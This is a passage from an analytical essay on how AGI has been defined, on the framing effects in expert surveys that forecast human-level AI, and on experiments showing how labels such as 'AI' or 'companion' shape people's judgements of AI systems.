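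LeCun had the stronger argument about what was missing, since the large language models that came next learned mostly from unlabelled text. "Narrow" was also an accurate description of the program that beat Lee, which could not play chess, but it was a less accurate description of the method. Anyone who relied on that label alone would have been surprised by AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017. It used a single learning procedure to master chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone, with a separately trained network for each game.

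### OpenAI's definition

In April 2018 OpenAI published its charter, which defines AGI as AI that outperforms people in "most economically valuable work" and commits the company to ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported this under a headline that used the phrase "with real intelligence". The phrase was close to "Real AI", a term Goertzel had rejected, and it implied that the intelligence of existing machines was not real.

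OpenAI's definition resembles the "employment test" that the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005, which would measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. OpenAI's definition has the advantage of describing something people can observe. But "most" economically valuable work could be measured by jobs, hours or wages, and a system could meet the definition on one measure and not another. What counts as most of this work may also change, because when machines take over a task and its price collapses, that task makes up a smaller share of economically valuable work.

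Legg himself favoured a definition based on how well a system copes with unfamiliar situations. He and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", a phrase that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote. Their formula is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Here *π* is the agent and *μ* is an environment, which could be a game, a maze or any other computable situation that gives rewards. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. The sum runs over all computable environments. Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in, so it has to learn.

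Perfect play in one environment adds at most that environment's weight to an agent's score. If describing Go takes at least 100 bits, a flawless Go player gains at most 2<sup>−100</sup> from it, which is practically nothing. The formula thus gives a precise reason for calling AlphaGo narrow. No program can calculate *K* for every environment, so researchers can only approximate the score.

Chollet's definition also rewards efficient learning. A machine that learned as fast as a bright ten-year-old, but knew no more than the child did, would do well by his standard and fail OpenAI's. A scientist might find this machine far more interesting than one that met OpenAI's definition, even though an investor might reasonably wait for the latter.

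### The values inside a definition

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that every definition of AGI depends on what its writers think worth building. They treat intelligence as a "thick" concept, like health, which describes something and evaluates it at the same time. They identify nine choices that definitions make:

| Choice | What definitions disagree about |
|---|---|
| Economic value | Whether paid work should be the standard |
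| Embodiment | Whether AGI must do physical tasks, such as making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen |
| Process | Whether AGI must work as human minds do or only match their results |
| Generality | Whether AGI needs to be good at everything |
| Individualism | Whether intelligence belongs only to single agents or also to groups |
| Goals | Whether intelligence includes judging which goals are worth pursuing |
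| Measurability | Whether every part of the definition must be testable |
| Tasks | Which abilities and benchmarks count most |
| The *g* factor | Whether to look in machines for the single general ability that some psychologists find in people |

These choices can affect how we judge a present system. A chatbot can't qualify as AGI if the definition includes physical tasks such as making coffee, but it might if only mental work counts. Goertzel saw the link with *g* as one of the term's strengths, while Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see it as a weakness, because a single underlying ability is only one of several possible explanations for test scores that rise and fall together.

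Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a good case that no definition of AGI is neutral. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, set out to provide a common language for comparing models, yet it rejected a rival definition partly because it might encourage dangerous systems. Whether a system meets a given definition can still be a factual question. OpenAI chose to value paid work, for example, but evidence can show whether a program outperforms accountants. Some of the nine choices also involve facts, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge that only evidence can settle whether human-like results require human-like processes.

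### How a promise becomes a requirement

A definition of a future machine can also direct the work of people building present ones. In the 1990s the Dutch researcher Harro van Lente described how this happens, and in 2006 Mads Borup and colleagues, van Lente among them, surveyed the field that had grown up around the question, the sociology of expectations. A typical sequence has four steps:

1. Someone promises that a technology will be possible and valuable.
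2. Funders and researchers find the promise credible and start projects.
3. They turn the promise into targets, which the people on those projects now have to meet.
4. They judge results by the targets, and use successes to support new promises and requests for money.

Moore's law, the forecast that chips would keep improving at a steady rate, is a standard example of a forecast that helped to make itself true. Bostrom wrote in 1998 that manufacturers relied on it when deciding what sort of chip to develop to stay competitive. A company that expected its rivals to keep up with the forecast had to keep up as well.

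Goertzel told Muehlhauser that a main goal of his early efforts to promote AGI was to make it easier to attract money or volunteers to his own projects. His collaborator Bruce Klein had tried to raise money from investors with little success, so he decided to raise the profile of AGI first. They held the 2006 workshop, and annual conferences followed from 2008, which Goertzel credits with making the subject more respectable.

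OpenAI went further and treated the promise of AGI as a reason to build leading AI systems now. Its charter says that the company "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affects society, and that this will take substantial resources. In 2019, Brockman and Sutskever's *The OpenAI Mission* presented a new legal structure as a way to raise more capital for building safe AGI.

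In the same month as OpenAI's charter, Clark (2018), the company's strategy and communications director, told Congress that much of its research pushed forward AI capabilities "in specific areas". One example was a system that beat human champions at the video game Dota 2. In Goertzel's vocabulary this was narrow AI, but given OpenAI's mission, it also counted as progress toward AGI. Whether it should have counted depended on how far its methods would carry over to other tasks, which winning at Dota 2 could not show.

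### Testing the "deep hype" account

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, takes a more hostile view of the same process. Ordinary hype raises expectations for a short time and often ends in disappointment. "Deep hype" consists of promises to transform civilisation at some vague and distant date, which can go on attracting money because almost nobody can check them in the present. The vagueness of AGI also helps these promises survive, since a company that misses one version of AGI can move on to another, whereas a promise about a specific product such as insulin can clearly fail.

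The paper is theoretical and draws on statements and documents from leading figures in AGI. Nobody had built Good's machine by the end of the twentieth century, but the idea was as appealing as ever. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) keeps OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit humanity but, unlike the company's charter, doesn't define AGI. It uses the term twice, compared with 12 times in the charter.

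Promoters' statements are good evidence of what they promised, but not of why people invested. Investors in OpenAI may have believed in AGI, or they may have expected to make money from chatbots. A better test would compare companies with similar products and sales, some of which promise AGI and some of which don't. If the deep hype account is right, the companies that promise AGI should raise more money and keep raising it after they miss their targets. If investment followed measured performance and sales equally closely in both groups, the account would lose much of its support.

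Predictions that people can check also count against the theory. In 1998, Bostrom forecast superhuman AI by the early 2030s, and Hendrycks and colleagues' scale measures progress without AGI having to arrive first. Both make the promise of AGI easier to examine than the theory suggests, though neither proves that AGI is coming.

The paper's history is also too simple. It dates the conception of AGI to the twenty-first century and describes AGI's champions as technologists, investors and writers who reject democratic regulation. But Gubrud used the term in 1997 to argue for arms control and an international security system.

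Even strong evidence of hype would not show how good the technology is. During Britain's railway mania of the 1840s, promoters oversold new lines and many investors lost their savings. But companies also built thousands of miles of track, and trains still run on much of it.

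## 2012 to 2026: expert forecasts change with the wording of the question

Surveys that ask AI researchers when human-level AI will arrive have produced answers decades apart, depending on the wording. The way a question describes a future system ought to influence researchers less than it influences most people, because they know present systems better.

### Müller and Bostrom's survey

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports on a questionnaire sent to 549 people in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They avoided "artificial general intelligence" because they thought a term already in use would associate the survey with certain groups or opinions. One expert wrote back unable to say what a typical human is,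 and Müller and Bostrom later thought they should perhaps have specified what "most" meant.

The median respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Only 170 people replied, or 31%, and some groups were much keener than others:

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 |
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 |
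| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 |

Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objects that only the 29 most-cited authors were leading experts, and that the largest group came from a conference about building general intelligence. That group's forecasts did make the overall date earlier, but the other groups' dates were only eight to ten years later.

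The question may have affected the answers more than the choice of people did. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 50 of 123 participants said machines would never be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Only 7 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents said HLMI would never have a 50% chance of existing. Since the two surveys reached different people, this comparison can't isolate the effect of the wording. To do that, researchers have to ask randomly chosen parts of the same group different questions.

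### Every task or every occupation

The research group AI Impacts and its collaborators have surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, in which 352 of the 1,634 people contacted replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports two further rounds, with 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. These surveys kept the name HLMI but made the definition stricter, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

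They put this question to some respondents, chosen at random, and asked others about the "full automation of labor". They defined that as the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 they told both groups to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in these years:

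| Survey | Every task (answers) | Every occupation (answers) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 (259) | 2138 (97) | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 (461) | 2164 (202) | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 (1,714) | 2116 (774) | 69 years |

Full automation should be at least as likely as HLMI by any given date, because an occupation is a collection of tasks, or one large task, and machines that can do every task can do every occupation. In 2023, however, respondents who were asked about tasks gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, while those asked about occupations gave full automation only a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

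The 69-year gap is large compared with the other differences in these surveys. The forecast date for HLMI moved by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. In 2016, researchers who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 44 years sooner than those who had studied in North America, while seniority and citations had very little relation to researchers' forecasts.

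According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, some AI researchers worried that the survey's funding and the framing of its questions had biased the results towards alarm. An unrepresentative sample would be a reason to distrust both dates, but it wouldn't explain the gap between them, because random assignment gave the two questions to similar groups of people.

Most reports of the survey give only the HLMI date, as a former AI Impacts employee points out in *High-Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*. Someone who reads that researchers expect human-level AI by 2047 will probably plan differently from someone who reads 2116. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) combines the two sets of answers into a single date, 2073, decades away from either group's answer.

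### Why the dates differ

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. Respondents may have thought the questions were about different events. "Task" may suggest something mental and well defined, whereas an occupation also involves physical work and vague responsibilities. The former AI Impacts employee's best guess is an explanation of this kind.

Vague responsibilities probably explain the answers better than physical work does. When Grace and colleagues asked the occupation group to name a job that machines would be among the last to take over, the most common category was computing and mathematics, followed by science. In 2023, respondents expected AI to be able to run a machine-learning study and write a publishable paper about it before 2047, but to be able to replace AI researchers only after 2047.

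Some respondents may have thought about when employers would actually replace people, despite the instruction not to. The phrase "full automation of labor" suggests this reading. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes the full-automation estimate as requiring "economic deployment", which the question had ruled out. Language models drafted most of this RAND report, and researchers checked it.

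Respondents may also have overlooked that "every task" includes the hardest task any worker does, so HLMI can't arrive before machines can do that one. The people asked about HLMI had first considered four tasks from a list of 39, many of them fairly easy, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. The occupation group had considered truck drivers, shop workers, surgeons and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated, so they had hard cases in mind when they reached the final question.

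Two other results support this explanation. In 2023 the average date for solving a famous open problem in mathematics was later than the date for HLMI. This does not show that individuals contradicted themselves, because few people answered both questions, and such problems might have been beyond human workers too. Between 2016 and 2023 the date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier, while 15 of the 18 task forecasts that Grace and colleagues compared moved later. These changes suggest that respondents did not work out the date for HLMI from the dates for particular tasks, although the changes could be consistent if only the hardest tasks had come to look easier.

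The word "occupation" could itself affect forecasts, perhaps by making people think of colleagues instead of capabilities. It is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Müller and Bostrom also defined HLMI in terms of professions and got a median of 2040. However, they asked about most professions, not all, and including the last few may push the date into the next century.

Finally, only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The comparison therefore shows that one set of questions produced later dates than another, but does not show that any single word caused the difference.

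AI Impacts could distinguish between some of these explanations by asking one group about the four occupations and then about every task. If that group answered close to 2116, the examples would be mainly responsible for the difference, whereas an answer still close to 2047 would mean the final question was mainly responsible.

### Other changes of wording

Grace and colleagues also varied the form of the answer. Half the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. These two forms are strictly equivalent, since someone who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years can say so in either. But in 2023 the forecast reached 50% after 17 years among those who gave years and after 34 years among those who gave probabilities. The 2016 and 2022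 surveys had differences in the same direction. This is the survey's clearest framing effect, because nothing else about the question changed. Both groups were forecasting HLMI, so the choice of category doesn't explain the difference.

The answers about human extinction are inconsistent in a similar way. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Other respondents estimated the chance that an inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome. The mean answers were closer, at 16.2% and 19.4%.

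Some changes of wording made almost no difference. One question asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and half the respondents saw a version with an additional example, on bias in AI systems. Their answers were practically the same as everyone else's.

In other cases, a change in wording that should have mattered seems to have had little effect. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers that defined human-level machine intelligence as machines doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That is a lower bar than "every task", but the forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching it by 2060, almost the same year as in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns against comparing the 2019 results directly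 with its own results, because so many of the questions had changed.

### The forecasts and what happened

In 2016, respondents also predicted when AI would reach 32 narrower milestones, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. They expected AI to write good high-school history essays by 2026, and chatbots were doing so by 2023. They expected it to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for students, in about 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, on which the best human scored 90. The respondents were too optimistic about robots, expecting one to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022.

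The surveys show that wording influences forecasts, but they can't show which wording distorts them or whether 2047 or 2116 is the better forecast. If both dates refer to the same event, at least one will be off by at least 34 years whenever it happens, because the dates are 69 years apart.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, asked researchers about methods instead of dates. In its *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the survey had 475 participants, 67% of them academics. The question covered all current approaches, not just the language models mentioned in that headline. The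 answers don't imply a date for AGI, because a researcher could think that scaling will fail and still expect a new method to produce AGI within five years.

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a panel of experts about AI. It asked them to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each description of AI progress at the end of 2030. The average expert's answer was 23% for "rapid" progress, with AI outcompeting any software engineer and developing new cures for cancer, and 28% for slow progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, had reported these percentages as the chances of rapid and slow progress.

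A predicted share of votes is different from a probability. If every member were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and most of the rest would choose "moderate", the average answer would be 23%, even though nobody thought "rapid" had any chance of winning the vote. The institute corrected the wording of its report.

Some other groups forecast earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a median of 2030 for machines better than humans at every cognitive task. The figure comes from participants in a 2025 forecasting survey, whose predictions of that year's benchmark scores had been about right. They were not a sample of AI researchers, and "cognitive" leaves out physical work, so it is impossible to say how much of the difference from 2047 comes from the wording. A newer AI Impacts survey would be easier to compare. In October 2025, AI Impacts'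 *FAQ* described the results of a fourth round, run in 2024, as coming soon.

### Forecasts and ratings of present systems

A researcher who expects human-level AI soon may think highly of today's systems, or may think poorly of them and expect a breakthrough. None of these surveys shows which is more common, because none asked people to rate a particular present system and compared the ratings with the dates they forecast.

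Grace and colleagues came closest when they asked respondents how far their own area of AI had moved towards human-level performance since they started working in it. If someone had seen 20% of the distance covered in five years, the rest would take another 20 years at the same pace. In 2023 the median projection from these answers was 19 years, close to the 24 years forecast for HLMI and far from the 93 years forecast for full automation. However, these are averages, and Grace and colleagues don't report whether the people who saw the most progress also gave the earliest dates. Too few people may have answered both questions, since each respondent received only some of them.

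The AAAI survey did cover present AI. Of the respondents who chose to answer that part, 79% disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matches reality. The question didn't distinguish overestimating AI from underestimating it, and it concerned other people's opinions more than the respondents' own.

Some of the task forecasts may be more useful. By October 2023, chatbots could already write simple sorting programs in Python, but Grace and colleagues still asked when AI would be able to do so. A respondent who answered "in five years" was in effect underrating present systems, or reading the task very strictly. The respondents who forecast when HLMI would arrive had first made forecasts for four tasks. Their anonymised answers are public, so a researcher could check whether those who underrated existing chatbots also expected HLMI later.

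## 2018 to 2026: experiments that describe the same system in different words

AI researchers' forecasts depend heavily on how a question describes a future system. Several teams have tested whether descriptions also affect judgements of present systems by giving randomly chosen groups different words for the same system, such as "algorithm", "AI" or "companion". Most of these teams did not measure how well the system worked, so their results can show that the wording changed people's judgements, but not that it made them less accurate.

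### Ten names for automated decision-making

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It’s a Computer Program! It’s an Algorithm! It’s AI!*, compared ten names that researchers had given to systems that make decisions or help people make them. For their first study they recruited 397 people, mostly from Britain, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant saw only one name, with no information about what the system was for, and rated it from 1 to 5 on several scales. The competence scale asked, for example, whether it had great capabilities and could adapt to changing situations. Another scale measured anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits to something that may lack them. It asked whether the system had intentions, desires or free will. The average ratings were:

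| Name | Competence | Anthropomorphism |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | 4.23 | 1.65 |
| Computer program | 4.10 | 1.76 |
| Artificial intelligence | 4.01 | 2.39 |
| Technical system | 3.88 | 1.74 |
| Robot | 3.85 | 1.90 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 1.97 |
| Automated system | 3.71 | 1.82 |
| Machine learning | 3.69 | 2.09 |
| Decision support system | 3.45 | 2.33 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.44 | 1.93 |

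Participants in Langer and colleagues' study rated the "sophisticated statistical model" 0.56 points lower on competence than "artificial intelligence", after adjusting for their interest in technology. But "computer" and "computer program" scored at least as high as "artificial intelligence". The term "artificial intelligence" stood out more for seeming human, although its average rating on that was still on the "disagree" side of the scale.

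Some of these differences may be accurate. A computer can do many more things than a statistical model can, so people who rate it as more capable are using the words correctly. The participants judged a word, not a particular system, so the study could not show that they were wrong.

The same participants also rated how well the system would do 13 tasks compared with a human, such as predicting the weather, evaluating job interviews and diagnosing mental illness. The name made no significant difference to these ratings. "Sophisticated statistical model" scored 0.007 points below "artificial intelligence", with a margin of error of about 0.27 points. The study could have missed a small effect, but probably not one as large as the gap in competence. The task mattered much more than the name, with participants rating the systems 1.7 points lower at diagnosing mental illness than at identifying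 faces.

The study suggests that a name can change people's general impression of a system without changing their predictions of how well it will do a task. People need those predictions to decide how to use a system. Someone considering letting a program screen job applications has to predict how well it will do that, and a belief in its "great capabilities" helps only if it improves the prediction. Researchers could also check the predictions against a real system's results. However, Langer and colleagues suspect that their question hid an effect, because a comparison with humans may have led people to think of every system as just "not a human".

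### Who should evaluate Chris?

For a second study, 622 participants read a short story about an employee called Chris. In one version, the decision-maker assigned Chris to check a part of a factory's machinery, using data on past breakdowns. In the other, it evaluated his work at a customer service centre from the content and tone of his calls. The decision-maker was either a human manager or a system with one of six names. Participants rated their trust in the decision from 1 to 7:

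| Decision-maker | Trust in evaluating work | Trust in assigning work |
|---|---|---|
| Human manager | 4.61 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Robot | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Automated system | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 |

"Artificial intelligence" had scored high on competence in the first study, but it was the name people trusted least to evaluate Chris. They also rated its evaluation the least fair, at 3.00, compared with 4.05 for the statistical model and 5.80 for the manager. People might react this way if they put the system in a category they see as both impressive and dangerous, but the two results come from different people answering different questions.

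People trusted the system called a "sophisticated statistical model" more than any other to evaluate Chris and less than any other to assign him work. The task again had a larger effect than the name, since trust in "artificial intelligence" was 2.46 points higher for assigning work than for evaluating it, about twice the largest gap between two names. The name had no significant effect on answers to a set of seven questions about whether the procedure was just.

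The stories came from an earlier study by Min Kyung Lee, who called the system an "algorithm". Lee found no significant difference between people's trust in the algorithm and in a human manager when the job was assigning work. Langer and colleagues found the same for "robot" and "computer program", but significantly lower trust than in the manager for the other four names. They conclude that the choice of word can determine whether one study confirms another. That may be true, but it can't explain why they found lower trust for "algorithm", the same word Lee used.

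Other researchers have found that names for advanced technology have mixed associations. In *Software Program, Bot, or Artificial Intelligence?* (2020), Shank, Burns and colleagues had 59 people rate 25 technology labels. Labels for autonomous or intelligent technology, such as "robot" and "artificial intelligence", averaged 2.30 for acting on their own, on a scale from 0 to 4, while labels for traditional technology, such as "laptop" and "website", averaged 1.44. But the first group scored lower than the second for goodness, at 0.96 against 1.60 on a scale from −4 to 4. Because the labels refer to different things, people may have been reacting to the things more than to their names. *Effect of wordings on public perception toward Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment with 552 participants in which the choice of term affected how anxious people felt about AI.

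### What people think of when they read "AI"

A label can only bring to mind what people already associate with it, and people associate quite different things with "AI". In 2018 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, surveyed 2,000 Americans. According to its *General attitudes toward AI*, GovAI asked some of them which of ten technologies used AI, without defining the term. It asked others, chosen at random, the same question about automation, machine learning or robotics.

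All ten technologies used AI or machine learning. Between 54% and 64% of the people asked about AI selected each of social robots, virtual assistants, driverless cars, smart speakers and autonomous drones. Most did not select Google Search, Google Translate, Facebook's photo tagging, or recommendations from Netflix and Amazon. GovAI's *Additional data analysis results* show that the term in the question affected how often people selected every technology except social robots. People asked about "automation" selected about one more technology on average than people asked about "AI".

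GovAI suggests that the AI effect may partly explain why respondents left out some technologies. This fits Google Search, which had long been commonplace, but 63% of respondents counted virtual assistants as AI, and those were also commonplace in 2018. People may have been looking for machines that talk or move by themselves. Carelessness also explains some of the missing answers. Only 68% of the people asked about robotics selected industrial robots, even though the name includes the word "robots".

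These are errors, because the question had right answers, but they are about where AI is used, not how well it works. Someone can use Google Translate every day and judge its quality accurately without realising that it is AI.

In another experiment in the same survey, GovAI asked people whether "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" required careful management. The differences between the three wordings were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Overall, 82% agreed, which left little room for the label to change the answer.

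*What Do People Really Think About AI?*, by Second Raven, describes a survey of 500 American adults in October 2025. In it, 50% agreed that products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. An AI interviewer then asked people what they had pictured. Most had thought of tools such as ChatGPT, others of search algorithms or fitness trackers, and some of an abstract or futuristic AI unlike anything they used.

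The larger difference was between people who thought only about effects on individuals and the 36% who also considered society. In the first group, 62% said the benefits were greater and 10% disagreed, compared with 31% and 39% in the second. The survey can't establish Second Raven's conclusion that what people were thinking about entirely determined their answers, because nobody assigned them to think about one thing or the other. Those who already disliked AI may have mentioned job losses to justify an answer they had just given.

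### AI helpers that did not exist

Placebo experiments are better at detecting distortion because the experimenters know that the AI contributed nothing. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) ran two experiments, with 369 and 100 participants, who solved word puzzles. They compared participants' expectations with and without the supposed support of an AI that adapted to them. There was no AI, and the puzzles were equally difficult in both conditions.

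People who believed they had AI support expected to do better on the puzzles, and they kept that belief after finishing. This is a distortion, since the system had not helped them. People with higher expectations also solved more puzzles, but that doesn't show that believing in the AI helped them, because people who are good at puzzles have reason to expect a good score.

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2024), in a paper subtitled *The Placebo effect is robust to negative descriptions of AI*, tried to lower people's expectations. They asked participants to tell letters apart and said that an AI would make their performance either better or worse, though again there was no AI. Participants had high expectations whichever description they got, and on average they did somewhat better when they thought an AI was present. Using a model of the decisions, the researchers attributed this advantage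 to participants gathering more information before they answered. In a follow-up study, the negative description again failed to lower expectations, as participants' belief that AI helps people outweighed the description they were given.

People who try harder because they think an AI is helping them may get the better score they predicted, even though they are wrong about the reason. A company that tests an AI product only against no product could make the same mistake. To measure what the product itself contributes, it would need a third group that uses a fake version.

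People can also believe an AI system's predictions without evidence that the system works. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), 238 participants evaluated fictitious predictions about their own behaviour that supposedly came from AI, astrology or a personality assessment. They found the AI predictions highly believable, and those who found the astrological predictions more believable also tended to believe the AI predictions more. This correlation suggests that some people trust AI for reasons largely unrelated to its record, but it does not show how much the word "AI" increased belief in the predictions.

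### A caring chatbot and a competent one

In a 2023 experiment, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had people talk to a real mental health chatbot after reading that it was caring, that it was manipulative or that it had no motives. According to Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023), most people in the "caring" group said that the chatbot cared, and people in the "no motives" group said that it did not. But only 24% of those who had read that it was trying to manipulate them into buying its service saw it as malicious.

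The experiment measured opinions of the chatbot, not whether its advice helped anyone, so it can't show which group judged it most accurately. In every study of this kind, people's expectations may also change how the chatbot behaves. This chatbot ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, whose replies depend on what the user types, so people who expected a caring chatbot may have written more warmly and got warmer replies. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found signs of such a feedback loop, and the description had a weaker effect with a simpler chatbot. The "caring" group may therefore have described its own conversations correctly, since people saw different behaviour from the same software.

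Describing a system as highly competent can also lower people's ratings of it. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, mention experiments in which researchers described a chatbot as being like a toddler, a dog or a trained professional. In one of them, *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe and colleagues (2020) had 260 people work with what they thought was an AI. Its replies came from humans who did not know which description each person had read. After using the system, people rated it more highly if the description had suggested low competence. In a separate study, though, descriptions that suggested high competence made more people want to try it.

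This looks like a contrast effect, in which people judge the system against its description. A company that calls its assistant "early AGI" might attract more customers but also disappoint more of them. The experiment is only indirect evidence for that, because people are familiar with toddlers and professionals but not with AGI.

### Companions and anthropomorphic wording

Two recent experiments seem to conflict on whether describing AI in human-like terms changes people's beliefs. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues, 2025) found that it did, while *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found that it made little difference.

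Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 470 Americans to watch one of three short videos or none. One video presented language models as machines that predict the next word, another as tools for everyday tasks, and the third as companions that could connect with people. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired. The companion group's average was 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. Its ratings were about half a point higher for both cognitive and emotional capacities, but almost the same for bodily ones such as tiredness. The result held when the researchers left out the five capacities that the companion video had referred to.

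The companion group attributed more of a mind to language models, but its average trust in their output was lower, at 4.31 out of 7 compared with 4.77 for the group that saw the tool video.

In a second study, 604 people watched the same videos or none and answered eight difficult two-choice factual questions with help from a fictitious language model called Theta. Chen and colleagues had prepared Theta's replies so that half were wrong and half contradicted themselves. One reply stated that people could scuba dive at a sunken city and also that diving there was completely banned. Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and the video they had watched did not significantly affect this overall rate.

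The one exception was the group that had seen the machine video, which agreed with 57% of the self-contradictory replies, compared with 62% across all groups. Chen and colleagues suggest that this video may encourage healthy scepticism. It may, but half of the self-contradictory replies gave the right answer, so rejecting more of them doesn't necessarily lead to more right answers. Useful scepticism would lower agreement with the wrong replies more than with the right ones.

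Using Theta also weakened the effect of the companion video. People who rated the mental capacities of language models after answering the questions gave lower cognitive ratings (5.41) than people who rated them straight after the video (5.83). Levin and Gaeth likewise found that experience with ground beef reduced the influence of its description.

Hou and colleagues changed the wording more narrowly. They took published articles about language models and recommendation systems and made two versions of each, with the same content. One version of a sentence said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages in one of the versions. The analysis covered 815 Americans, including a fifth group that read about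 the dangers of AI.

Hou and colleagues measured 13 outcomes, including who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether AI will replace workers, whether humans might lose control of it, and whether it is good for society. When they combined the results for both technologies, the evidence on 12 outcomes favoured no meaningful difference between the versions. The evidence was inconclusive on whether AI will match human teachers. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Unlike an ordinary significance test, this method can provide evidence that an effect is absent.

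The 97 people who read the text about dangers became less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The evidence for the first change was very strong, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they became more worried about humans losing control of AI, and it suggested little or no change in their overall view of AI replacing workers. Other researchers have used news headlines to test whether such warnings also draw concern away from present harm.

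This part of the study only compared answers before and after the reading. The question about society was the same both times, so the change in those answers is fairly convincing. The questions about safety testing differed, so some of the change there could come from the questions themselves.

The two experiments are compatible if content matters more than style. The companion video claimed that language models could be social partners, and the text on dangers made claims about what AI might do, whereas Hou and colleagues' two versions made the same claims in different words. Their readers had probably also seen AI described in human terms many times, so a few more pages may have added little.

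The studies also asked different questions. Chen and colleagues asked about minds, a topic clearly related to their video about companionship, while Hou and colleagues asked about jobs, safety tests and legal or moral responsibility. Chen and colleagues also found little effect when they measured whether people accepted Theta's answers, which has less to do with minds. An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the claims and the style independently and asking every participant both kinds of question.

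"Early AGI" is more like a claim about what a system can do than a style of description, so it might influence people more than a verb like "think" does. But it is only two words long, so it might influence them less than the companion video, which lasted several minutes.

### The missing experiment on the word "AGI"

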